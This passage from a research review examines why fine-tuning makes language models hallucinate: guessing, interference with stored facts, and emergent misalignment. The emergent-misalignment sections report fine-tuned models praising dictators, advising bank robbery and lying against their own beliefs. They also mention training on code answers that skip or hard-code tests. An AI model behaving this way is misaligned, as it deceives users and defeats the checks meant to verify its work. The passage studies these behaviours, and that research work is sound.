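on average. When abstaining also cost 3 points, guessing was the better bet, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining cost nothing, it abstained.

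Kang and colleagues also tested longer answers, using the opening sentences of Wikipedia articles about people, books and films as targets. After SFT on these, only 47% of the claims in the model's biographies and 45% of those in its plot summaries were true. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, a television puppet show, it described a small, yellow, furry dog. Training on encyclopedia text therefore didn't prevent false claims, but the study can't show whether SFT made the model less accurate, because it gives no comparable figure for the base model.

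For these long answers they also trained reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, and found the same problem as in behaviour cloning. A reward model trained on graded answers from GPT-3.5, which contained many true claims beyond the reward model's own knowledge, learned to score unfamiliar claims highly in general. One trained on graded answers from Llama 2 7B itself, whose unfamiliar claims were mostly false, scored such claims lower. Reinforcement learning raised the share of true claims in biographies from 47% to 53% with the first reward model and to 64% with the second. For plot summaries, the share was 54% with the first and 80% with the second.

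A model that lacks the answer to a trivia question can get it right only by luck, however it is trained. In these experiments, the target answers for unfamiliar questions determined whether the model made up an answer or admitted that it had none, which is slightly different from what Schulman claimed. Making up answers is a large part of what users mean by hallucination, and the result also offers a natural explanation for why models accept false premises. A question about the first person on Mars has no answer to retrieve, so a model whose examples taught it to answer unfamiliar questions with specifics should give a name and a date. Kang and colleagues did not test such questions.

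The two studies are also in some tension. Kang's models guessed where they lacked knowledge but still answered familiar questions correctly. After long training, Gekhman's model began to miss questions it had once always answered correctly. If a habit of guessing explains both results, the habit must at some point spread to questions the model could answer without guessing, and the blind-guess hypothesis doesn't explain why it would.

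### How far later work supports the idea

PaLM 2 and Llama 2 are now several generations old, so it matters whether the findings hold elsewhere. Gekhman and colleagues point to three other studies from 2024 that agree with theirs. Ghosal and colleagues found that fine-tuning on well-known facts left models more factual than fine-tuning on obscure ones. Ren and colleagues found a consistent pattern when they compared wholly known with wholly unknown training sets on multiple-choice questions. In the most telling study, Lin and colleagues used a pretrained model to generate fine-tuning targets with and without retrieved documents. The model trained on the targets generated with documents was less factual, even though the documents should have made those targets more accurate. Meta also applied the idea to Llama 3 by matching the fine-tuning examples to what the model had learned in pretraining.

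In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) applied the SliCK grades to two newer models, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B, and trained each on MaybeKnown facts alone. About half of those facts became HighlyKnown, which supports the finding that this grade is useful. Among facts outside the training set that the models had not known at all, 8% rose to MaybeKnown or better for LLaMA3 and 3% for Qwen2. But both models also got worse on some facts they had known well: Qwen2 no longer gave the right answer as its first choice under any of the prompts for 9% of its HighlyKnown facts, and LLaMA3 for 1%. Some of these changes are due to chance, since grades shift a little whenever researchers repeat the questioning. *Gradual Learning* did not vary the share of Unknown examples, so it did not test the central result of Gekhman and colleagues on these models.

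### A habit of guessing, or lost knowledge

The losses in Qwen2 are hard to explain on the guessing view, because the training set contained no Unknown facts that could have taught the model to guess. They also highlight an ambiguity that Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge in their own results. When a fine-tuned model misses a question it used to get right, it may still hold the answer but produce something else, as the behaviour-cloning argument suggests. Or the training may have overwritten the answer, so that the model has to guess. Gekhman and colleagues counted both as hallucination and did not try to separate them.

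Closed-book accuracy falls by the same amount whether the model learns to guess or loses facts it knew. Changes to weights that many facts depend on could also explain why accuracy falls on new kinds of question, even though that looks like a general habit of guessing. This doubt applies less to Kang's results, because they concern answers the model never had.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the model has learned to guess, better training targets for unfamiliar questions should help, and the old answers should still be recoverable from the model. If the model has lost those answers, training it to say "I don't know" will not bring them back, and the developer has to prevent that loss during training on the new facts.

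## The view that new facts damage old ones

A model learns a new fact by changing weights that also encode facts it already has, so learning where one town is can make it wrong about another. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) argue that this kind of forgetting explains the drop in accuracy that Gekhman and colleagues had measured two years earlier. If so, the lost answers may have little to do with a habit of guessing. The paper uses "hallucination" narrowly, to mean answers lost in fine-tuning.

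In the strongest version of this view, unfamiliar targets damage a model's knowledge only when the model learns them, and they damage only what it knows about similar things. If this is right, a developer could keep every unfamiliar fact in the dataset and change the training method instead.

### Known answers lost as new ones arrive

Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 8,000 questions that it reliably answered correctly and 8,000 that it never did, using the SliCK method to sort them. They tested it on other questions that it had reliably answered correctly before fine-tuning. In the first pass or two over the data, the model learned the question format and reached 93% on the test. Its score then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown facts, and levelled off once it had learned them. When they left out the unknown facts, it finished at 95.8%. Two larger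 models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, finished at 85–86% with the unknown facts and 95–97% without them.

Accuracy fell more on facts that the model knew less firmly, dropping from 64% to 43% on those it had got right under only some prompts. The exception was the facts it knew least well, which were never its top answer. Accuracy on these started at about 15% and stayed near 14% after training on the full mixture, but fell to 4–5% after training on well-known facts alone, which is another reason not to train only on what a model knows best.

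### Invented cities and random codes

Kaplan and colleagues considered three causes. The model might learn to answer whether or not it has stored the relevant facts, as Schulman argued. It might run out of capacity, so that new facts replace old ones on any subject. Or new facts might interfere only with stored facts about similar subjects.

To separate these, they taught the model made-up facts about which country a place is in. Some places had city-like names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The countries were real, and the question format and training procedure were the same for both. The model learned all the invented facts in every version, so how well it learned them can't explain differences in forgetting.

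With a million city-like names, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points from its peak. With random codes, it fell by 0 to 4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million. If limited capacity were the cause, a million codes should have been about as harmful as a million names. Replacing the real countries with invented country names or codes made little difference. The loss was 38 to 41 points with city-like places and about 4 with coded ones.

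They then made the names gradually less city-like by replacing one or two pieces of each with pieces of random code. Before fine-tuning, they used cosine similarity to measure how similar the model's internal representation of each kind of name was to its representations of real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

| Name of the invented place | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places after 10,000 facts |
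|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The steady rise is better evidence than the contrast between names and codes, because names and codes differ in many ways besides similarity. But all of this evidence comes from one small model and one kind of question.

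### Why similar names would interfere

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model as an associative memory, a store that pairs each subject with its answer. The subject $x$ has a key $k_x$, which is the model's internal representation of it, and each possible answer $y$ has an output direction $u_y$. A matrix $W$ holds all the pairs, and the model gives whichever answer has the highest score:

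$$s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x$$

One training step on a new subject with answer $a$ changes $W$, and so changes the scores for an old subject too:

$$\Delta s_y(\text{old}) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u}\rangle \times \langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\bar{u}$ is the average output direction, weighted by the probability the model currently gives each answer. The first part of the formula is the push towards the new answer, and the last factor is the overlap between the two keys, so the push on an old subject is proportional to that overlap.

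Suppose a model scores Italy 1.0 higher than Greece as the location of Milan, and each training step on a new Greek place narrows that gap by 0.1 times the new place's overlap with Milan. If the new place is Bergadena, with an overlap of 0.7, each step narrows the gap by 0.07, so after 15 steps Greece has gained 1.05 and the model puts Milan in Greece. If the new place has a random code and an overlap of 0.05, 15 steps narrow the gap by only 0.075, and Italy still leads by 0.925.

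In a real training set, the new places belong to many countries, so the pushes partly cancel. The remaining push grows with the square root of $S$, the sum of the squared overlaps. Ten thousand new names with an overlap of 0.7 give $\sqrt{S} = 70$, while a million new codes with an overlap of 0.05 give only 50, so the codes could do less damage. An old answer is also easier to overturn when its initial lead is small, which fits the heavier losses among half-known facts.

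But the measured similarity of the codes was 0.45, not 0.05, so a million codes give $\sqrt{S} = 450$. That is over six times the figure for ten thousand city-like names, yet the codes caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the names. Kaplan and colleagues claim only that their account predicts which condition does more damage, and with these raw similarities its prediction for this comparison is wrong.

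A possible repair comes from *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026), which analyses a similar memory in which all keys share a component. When the new answers are spread over the whole vocabulary, the pushes through this shared component largely cancel. The invented places were spread evenly over the world's countries, so much of the 0.45 may be harmless similarity of this kind.

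### Whether the old answers are gone

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) reported earlier evidence that new subjects disturb stored facts in *How do language models learn facts?*. They trained a small language model from scratch on biographies of 64,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it on new people. Its recall of the old ones collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the new data helped only partly. In another test, fine-tuning on people who had appeared in the original training data, but rarely, caused no such collapse and raised accuracy on them from about 50% to nearly 70%.

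Zucchet and colleagues reproduced the collapse in a much simpler network that matched each random key to one of 30 values. The network had to output a value for every key before and after fine-tuning, so a new tendency to guess can't explain the collapse.

A model may still store facts that it fails to recall. Palit and colleagues trained a model on biographies and then on new people whose details came from only part of the range of answers it had learned. Recall of old facts with answers outside that part collapsed, partly recovered while training continued on the new facts alone, and then slowly declined. At first, training moved all the old representations in the same direction, towards the new answers. This shift disrupted recall of the old facts but left their representations arranged as before relative to one another. Once the model had learned the new facts, the shift made them harder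 to tell apart, and further training reversed it. But changes specific to individual facts kept building up and caused the slow decline. In a pretrained language model, removing one direction from each weight update restored recall of old facts.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, also found traces of answers that a model no longer gave. They taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another. Training raised the probability of each fact's original statement, and a median of 69% of that rise remained for facts that the model could no longer use in any test question. These facts came from recent fine-tuning, so those from pretraining may behave differently.

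The same study found that the wording of new examples affects how much older knowledge the model can still use. After training on all twenty facts, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier ones when each fact was taught with one repeated statement, and 46% when each was taught with 24 varied examples. In a follow-up, varying the examples for later facts raised retention of an earlier fact by about 38 points, but varying the examples for the earlier fact itself had no clear effect. Curators can therefore present unfamiliar facts in more varied ways instead of dropping them.

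Kaplan and colleagues saw signs of lasting change in their model. Its representations of real places moved, and they did not all move together, so their positions relative to one another changed. But the researchers acknowledge that some of the lost answers may still be in the model.

### Two remedies that leave the data alone

The first remedy, self-distillation, lets the model learn the new facts but penalises other changes in its answers. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learned the format, and froze a copy as the "teacher". They then trained on the full mixture with a second term in the loss:

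$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_{\text{model}})$$

The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token have moved from the teacher's, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The method needs no pretraining data because it compares the model with the teacher on the fine-tuning examples.

The second remedy is to train only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and freeze the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and store much of a model's factual knowledge.

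| Training on known and unknown facts | New facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

Self-distillation cut the loss from about 15 points to 2 with little reduction in new learning. Penalising weight changes worked much less well, and none of the weight-based methods that kept new learning near its usual level got above 83.4%. The associative-memory account suggests this is because a limit on the size of a weight change applies regardless of which old facts the change would affect.

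Training only the attention layers protects old facts because the model hardly learns the new ones. The model still learned the question format, scoring 94.6% on the known training examples. The method therefore suits datasets meant to teach style or format, not facts.

Kaplan and colleagues tested both remedies on ordinary assistant data, using 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. Accuracy on known facts was 79.5% after ordinary SFT, 85.2% after self-distillation and 86.0% after attention-only training. On AlpacaEval, in which another model judges the answers, the three methods scored 50.5%, 52.3% and 47.2% respectively, compared with about 39% for the model before fine-tuning.

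The factual test had only 229 questions, so the gap between ordinary SFT and self-distillation is about 13 questions. The reported 7.4-point loss under ordinary SFT is measured from the run's peak of 86.9%, reached after three passes, and the loss relative to the model before fine-tuning was 2.6 points. Stopping after three passes would have left the model trained with ordinary SFT at least as accurate on known facts as either remedy did, although the difference is too small to mean much.

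### What remains of the guessing explanation

The random codes rule out a habit of guessing that applies equally to every question. Training on a million of them taught the model to name a country for places it had never encountered, and its answers about real places barely got worse. But a habit can depend on what the question looks like. Under the blind-guess hypothesis, a model could easily learn to guess about "Loc_fcfb46ee" and still answer questions about Milan. An invented name like Bergadena is harder to tell from that of an obscure real town, so guessing would spread further as the invented names became more realistic, which would also produce the graded result.

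The success of self-distillation does not settle the matter either, because a penalty on changed answers would also restrain a growing habit of guessing. The internal measurements are clearer evidence for interference. The model's representations of real places drifted by about 11% when it learned city-like names, but by only 5% when it learned codes or was trained with self-distillation. A sharper test would be to check which wrong country the model gives for Milan instead of Italy. If interference is the cause, it should be the country of the invented names most like "Milan". In Palit and colleagues' simple memory, the answers to old facts did drift towards those of the most similar new ones.

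Some evidence still favours guessing as the explanation. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave a model biographies of invented people, then fine-tuned it on questions about four attributes, such as birth year and university. When every training question about one attribute concerned unknown people, accuracy on known people fell by about half for that attribute, for example from 54.9% to 25.2% for birth years. For the other three attributes, which still had known examples, accuracy fell by at most about 5% of its previous level. A small number of unknown birth years did severe harm when the training data included no known ones, but little harm when it did.

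The blind-guess hypothesis would explain this if the model had learned to produce a likely year regardless of the name. Dang and colleagues found signs of this. The model's attention to the person's name fell as the share of unknown facts rose, and a penalty that kept this attention steady reduced the damage. But Zucchet and colleagues found that attention patterns barely changed while recall collapsed, so the cause may depend on the data.

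The damage in this experiment was about as severe after one training pass as after twenty, so the early stopping that protected Gekhman and colleagues' model would not have helped. Ending the training with a small batch of known facts restored much of the lost accuracy, even for an attribute that the batch didn't cover. The model can't have relearned that attribute's answers from the batch, so it must still have had them.

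Interference is therefore the better explanation for much of the forgetting that Kaplan and colleagues measured, but probably not for all of it. Their test did not measure invented answers, because it contained only questions that the model could already answer. The attention-only model, for instance, learned almost none of the 8,000 unknown facts, but it may still have learned to answer when it did not know the answer. Some of that behaviour begins before fine-tuning. Zucchet and colleagues' model began to give confident but wrong details about unfamiliar people as soon as it had learned about others in pretraining, although it was less confident about the unfamiliar people. Self-distillation would not obviously help with this, since the teacher model has been trained only to answer questions, never to decline them.

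## The view that false answers change behaviour everywhere

Training a model on bad answers in one subject can change how it responds to questions about unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues reported the first clear case in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's older GPT-4o model on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for harmful or dishonest behaviour on unrelated prompts after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. When Betley and colleagues presented nearly identical code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, so the code alone can't have caused it.

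One explanation is that a training response carries information about the kind of person who would write it. Code with an unexplained security hole suggests a malicious or careless author, but if the code is part of a course exercise, the author is more likely to be a teacher. On this explanation, training a model on responses it recognises as false teaches it to answer like someone who says false things on every subject. Under the strong form of this view, hallucination, false-premise acceptance and overconfidence are traits of a single character, so a few thousand wrong answers about cooking could make a model less honest about medicine.

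### Why a narrow lesson would spread

A base model has learned from text by many kinds of writer, so it can continue a passage as an encyclopedist, a satirist or a liar would. Fine-tuning makes the target responses more likely, and one way to do that is to favour a kind of speaker who would have written them. A model that does this also takes on the speaker's other habits.

Bayes' rule gives an idealised version of the argument. Let $D$ be $n$ training examples, with prompts $x_i$ and targets $y_i$, and suppose the model has only two kinds of speaker to choose from:

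$$\frac{P(\text{deceiver}\mid D)}{P(\text{honest}\mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{deceiver})}{P(\text{honest})}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{deceiver})}{P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{honest})}$$

Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the speaker is a deceiver, and that an honest speaker would name Jeddah as the Saudi capital one time in 1,000 and a deceiver one time in ten. Training on that answer multiplies the odds by 100, to 1 to 10, and a second answer like it raises them to 10 to 1 in favour of the deceiver. A wrong birth year for an obscure painter has little effect on the odds, because the model hasn't learned the right year and so assigns the wrong one about the same probability for either speaker.

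The calculation shows why it matters whether the model recognises a claim as false, although gradient descent doesn't literally apply Bayes' rule. Of the four combinations of truth and belief described earlier, only false claims that the model recognises as false should do broad damage. True facts that the model doesn't know shouldn't do this kind of damage, though Schulman argues that they cause guessing.

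### Measuring a trait inside the model

To test this, researchers need a way to tell whether a model has moved towards such a character. Chen, Arditi and colleagues supplied one in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activations (the numbers that its layers compute as it processes text) that tracks a trait. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) follows their method for hallucination, which works like this:

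1. Put the same questions to the model under two system prompts, or standing instructions. One encourages it to hallucinate, and the other simply asks it to be helpful.
2. Have another model judge the answers for coherence and for the trait, and filter them accordingly.
3. Record the activations at every layer for the remaining answers.
4. Average the activations over each set of answers and subtract one average from the other.

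*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses the same difference of averages for each trait and layer. In symbols, the persona vector is

$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{with}} - \bar{a}_{\text{without}}$$

where $\bar{a}_{\text{with}}$ is the average activation over answers that show the trait and $\bar{a}_{\text{without}}$ is the average over answers that don't. Each answer counts once, through the mean activation of its tokens. Projecting a model's activations onto this vector measures how strongly the trait is present. Adding a multiple of the vector while the model writes, which researchers call steering, strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

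Chen, Arditi and colleagues extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination. They fine-tuned models on medicine, code, mathematics and opinions, using target responses with two levels of mistakes. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reports that models showed a trait more strongly the further fine-tuning moved them along its vector, and that training on invalid solutions to mathematics problems made a model more evil. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) adds that steering along these vectors could induce or suppress the changes.

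Researchers build the hallucination vector by comparing ordinary answers with answers written under an instruction to hallucinate. Movement along it therefore means that the model has come to resemble one that was told to make things up. This is a limitation because a model that guesses after learning from its training examples to answer everything might differ internally.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found these directions in OLMo-3, an open model, within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and they remained largely effective for steering the finished assistant. Fine-tuning could therefore use characters that the model already represents before fine-tuning begins, though the finding doesn't prove that it does.

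### Bad advice and the "toxic persona"

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, extended Betley's experiment from code to advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, car maintenance and mathematics, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. An obviously wrong answer might tell someone never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong answers contained more technical detail and were harder to spot.

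They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set and tested it on 44 prompts, such as a request for ways to make money quickly. An answer counted as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical, so a factual error alone didn't count. Training on wrong answers caused misalignment in every field, while training on correct answers never did. For example, a model trained on bad car advice responded to the request for quick money by telling the user to rob a bank.

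Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones. This fits the view poorly, because a blatant error should be stronger evidence of a bad speaker. The grading may partly explain the result, since it counted absurd answers as incoherent rather than misaligned, and models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers.

To see what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into millions of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They selected 1,000 features whose activity had risen after fine-tuning and steered the model with each. Ten affected misalignment most. The strongest of these, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", is active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. The change in its activity separated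 every misaligned model from every aligned one. Several of the other nine are active on sarcasm.

Steering GPT-4o towards the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less factually accurate. Steering it towards a feature for sarcasm and satire did reduce its factual accuracy. Malicious behaviour and false claims may therefore have separate internal causes, even when the same data produces both.

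Wang and colleagues came closest to testing hallucination itself in a side experiment, where they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that used cheats such as skipping the tests or hard-coding the expected results. The model scored zero for misalignment. But compared with a model trained on honest programming answers, it hallucinated more about events after its knowledge cutoff and more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have. It can't have copied these invented facts from its training answers, which were all code. Steering towards the toxic persona also increased invented facts of this kind, though not ordinary factual errors. However, a reasoning model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning did not invent more facts.

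The results are more reassuring for honest mistakes, which are what most curators worry about. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 5,000 poor human-written solutions to mathematics problems, and on 6,000 vulnerable functions from real software. After they excluded incoherent versions of the model, misalignment stayed below 1%, and the toxic persona was not very active. The speaker account can explain the difference, since the synthetic errors came from a model told to be wrong and most of the human ones presumably came from people trying to be right. But the two kinds of error also differ in style and severity.

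### Five grades of harmless error

Bad medical advice is both false and dangerous, so it can't show whether falsehood alone is enough to change behaviour everywhere. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues removed most of the danger by using grade-school mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. They had a model write wrong answers and then rewrite each one three times to make it worse. A second model scored every version for wrongness, and the researchers sorted the answers into five grades. In one set, the question is where to see the Eiffel Tower. The mildest answer is Madrid, the middle one is London, and the worst is that the tower floats in the Gulf of Mexico. The grades seem rough, since Madrid is no closer to the truth than London.

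They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from April 2026, on each grade and then asked it unrelated questions. Among the models trained on wrong mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% at the mildest grade to over 60% at the worst. In each of the four subjects, misalignment on Betley's test questions was higher when the base model's belief in the targets had been lower, with correlations above 0.8. General knowledge mostly held up, so forgetting does not explain the change.

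The earlier experiments on wrong reasoning traces could not have detected this change, because they scored only final answers. Many of their traces were also close to the mildest grade here.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues then had the fine-tuned models answer 50 neutral questions and projected the activations onto eight persona vectors. Dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism (manipulative self-interest) shifted most, and they shifted further as the training answers got worse. Hallucination, also among the eight, shifted less than these three. A lack of hedging in the targets can't explain the rise in overconfidence, because the researchers forbade hedging in the correct targets too. However, they measured overconfidence as movement along an internal direction and did not compare the models' confidence with their accuracy, so calibration may not have changed.

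### A false fact with a story around it

Developers rarely train models on thousands of deliberate errors, but they do update single facts. Training on an update that contradicts what the model has learned is like training on a false claim. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues took twelve facts that the base model had firmly learned, including the result of the 2016 Brexit referendum, and created two false datasets for each.

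For the "instructed" version, they told the model that wrote the targets to answer incorrectly, as if Remain had won, and never to admit that this was false. For the "immersive" version, they described a world in which Remain had won and what followed from it, and told the model that it knew this to be true. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning, so the training data contained only questions and answers.

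Both versions taught the model to assert the false fact, but the immersive one caused less misalignment for all twelve facts on Betley's questions and for eleven of the twelve on a second set. The researchers then used a truth probe, a small classifier that estimates from a model's activations whether a statement is true. After immersive training, the probe usually scored the false fact as truer than the real one. After instructed training, it often still scored the real fact as truer, and the larger that gap was, the more misaligned the model was. The correlation was 0.96, excluding one outlier about Pluto.

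A coherent story therefore limits the damage to other subjects, but a user who asks about Brexit still gets the same false answer, and the model may no longer represent the true answer as true.

### Is disbelief the cause?

The graded experiment is correlational, and the worst and mildest answers differ in other ways besides how strongly the model disbelieves them. Many of the worst answers are nonsensical, so the model might be learning to write nonsense in a serious tone.

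The comparison of framings holds the false fact constant but not the wording. A classifier that only counted words could tell instructed from immersive answers 89% of the time, although it did little better than chance on facts it hadn't seen. The instructed answers also scored higher on the sycophancy vector for all seven facts checked. Something in their manner might therefore cause the misalignment, whatever the model believes. Belief can't be the full explanation, because at the same level of surviving belief the immersive models were less misaligned than the instructed ones.

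The probe results from the two experiments are also hard to reconcile. With single facts, misalignment was highest where the probe still clearly separated truth from falsehood, but in the graded experiment it was highest where the probe separated them least. For the graded experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues rely on multiple-choice questions, in which the model still gave the true answer a higher probability than the false ones it wrote when answering freely. They describe both patterns as "internal inconsistency", an explanation that is difficult to refute because it fits strong and weak probe readings equally well.

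A cleaner experiment would vary only the model's belief. Researchers could first train one copy of a model on separate documents to believe that Remain won, then fine-tune that copy and an untouched one on identical answers. If disbelief causes the misalignment, the untouched copy should become much more misaligned than the other.

The evidence that the effect works through existing personas is stronger. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a small set of directions, present before fine-tuning, shared by four unrelated kinds of bad data. Ordinary fine-tuning on bad data led to 27.7% misaligned answers. Removing these directions from the activations throughout training reduced that to zero, and adding them to a model with no such training produced up to 45.4%. Both interventions changed the rate of misalignment, so the directions are unlikely to be just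 a by-product of it. However, these figures are for misaligned answers, not false claims.

### How far the change spreads

Behaviour does not change equally on all prompts. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested 12 combinations of model and bad dataset on 822 varied prompts. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the base model's representation of each prompt lay from the average of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the models tended to give less harmful answers to prompts that lay further away, and the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73. The type of prompt may explain part of this, because for three of the four datasets, more open-ended requests also lay closer to the training data.

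When Li, Dai and colleagues changed only the format, recasting bad advice as code or insecure code as advice, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. They also found no single direction behind all cases of misalignment. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own misalignment direction reduced the share of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%.

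They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to an evil persona. They argue that if it were, the affected models should behave like models told to act evil, which on average showed almost no link between distance and harm. The results for individual models are less consistent.

| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Told to act evil | Shown eight evil answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
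| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |

The average correlation for models told to act evil is −0.08, largely because a strong negative correlation in Olmo cancels a strong positive one in Gemma. In Olmo, the instruction produced almost the same pattern as fine-tuning. The results rule out a character that takes over completely, but they would fit well with one that emerges more strongly in contexts resembling the training data.

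### Hallucination or dishonesty

If a fine-tuned model writes that the Eiffel Tower is in London but picks Paris from a list of cities, it still has the correct answer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) adopts a definition under which a false answer is a lie only if the speaker knows the correct one, and *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) treats an answer as dishonest if it contradicts the model's own belief. By these standards, many of the wrong answers in *Knowingly Wrong* are closer to lies than to the guesses Schulman had in mind, though they would still count as hallucinations in the broadest sense.

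Calling a false answer a lie requires reading the model's beliefs correctly, but ordinary hallucinations also leave traces of the truth. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) used probes to separate confident correct answers from confident wrong ones, and in the middle layers they scored roughly 0.77 to 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An internal trace of the truth therefore isn't enough to distinguish a lie from a mistake. A weak probe reading doesn't settle the question either, since a truth probe can fail even when the truth is still recoverable from the activations (*The Truth Was Never Gone*, 2026).

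Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, combined probes with a test of behaviour. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3.3 70B to play each of 15 historical characters, such as Darwin, and another copy on bad medical advice. They wrote false claims into each model's side of a conversation and then challenged the model. The role-playing models defended only 14% of the false claims that their characters would have believed, and those claims moved up by just 0.05 on the probe's scale from false to true. The misaligned model, trained on the bad medical advice, defended 56% of its false claims, compared with 35% of true ones. Claims that denied or endorsed historical atrocities moved up by 0.28, while neutral facts hardly moved.

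A misaligned model may therefore acquire some false beliefs about morally charged history while its knowledge of ordinary facts stays mostly unchanged. If it then gets an ordinary fact wrong, it is more likely to have misreported the fact than to have lost knowledge of it.

On this view, "I don't know" targets would only teach the model to withhold an answer that it has. The curator should instead remove targets that contradict what the model knows, and can safely keep true facts that it doesn't know, which the guessing view would remove. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not test whether such facts are safe to train on, because their single-fact experiments excluded facts that the base model didn't already hold.

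## The view that fine-tuning data is a minor cause

According to the four views so far, the cause lies in the SFT examples. Proponents of a fifth view mainly blame pretraining, which leaves gaps in a model's knowledge, and developers' practice of selecting and rewarding models for answering anyway. Perfecting every SFT target, they argue, would change neither. Those who hold the strongest form of this view accept that bad examples do some harm but expect the effects of later training to far outweigh it.

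### Errors that begin in pretraining

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a base model would make errors even if its training text contained no false statements. They compare writing with the easier task of judging whether a statement is valid. Any language model can serve as a judge: count a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and as an error otherwise. Then test the judge on a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors. The model's error rate when it writes satisfies

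$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of the mixture that it misjudges, $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous answers, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration.

If a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, a model that always gives a date has no basis for preferring one, so it assigns each a probability of 1/365. This is below the judge's threshold of one over the number of wrong answers, or 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. That is correct for the erroneous half of the mixture and wrong for the valid half, so $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is one half. With one valid date, 364 wrong ones and no miscalibration, the model's error rate is at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%.

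How often will a model face such a question? Imagine ten statements of birthdays in the training text: six about Einstein, two about Marie Curie and one each about two obscure painters. Two of the ten concern someone whose birthday appears only once, so the "singleton rate" is 20%. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, this is also roughly the chance that the next birthday to come up belongs to someone the text never covered. For arbitrary facts like these, which follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues show that with at least 99% probability

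$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $\text{sr}$ is the singleton rate, $N$ is the number of training statements and $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. With 100 million statements and a singleton rate of 20%, the bound is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18, less any miscalibration. With a million statements it drops to about 8%, and with ten thousand it guarantees nothing.

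The result also covers training text that sometimes admits ignorance. A model learns to admit ignorance as often as the text does, just as it copies annotators, regardless of what the model itself knows.

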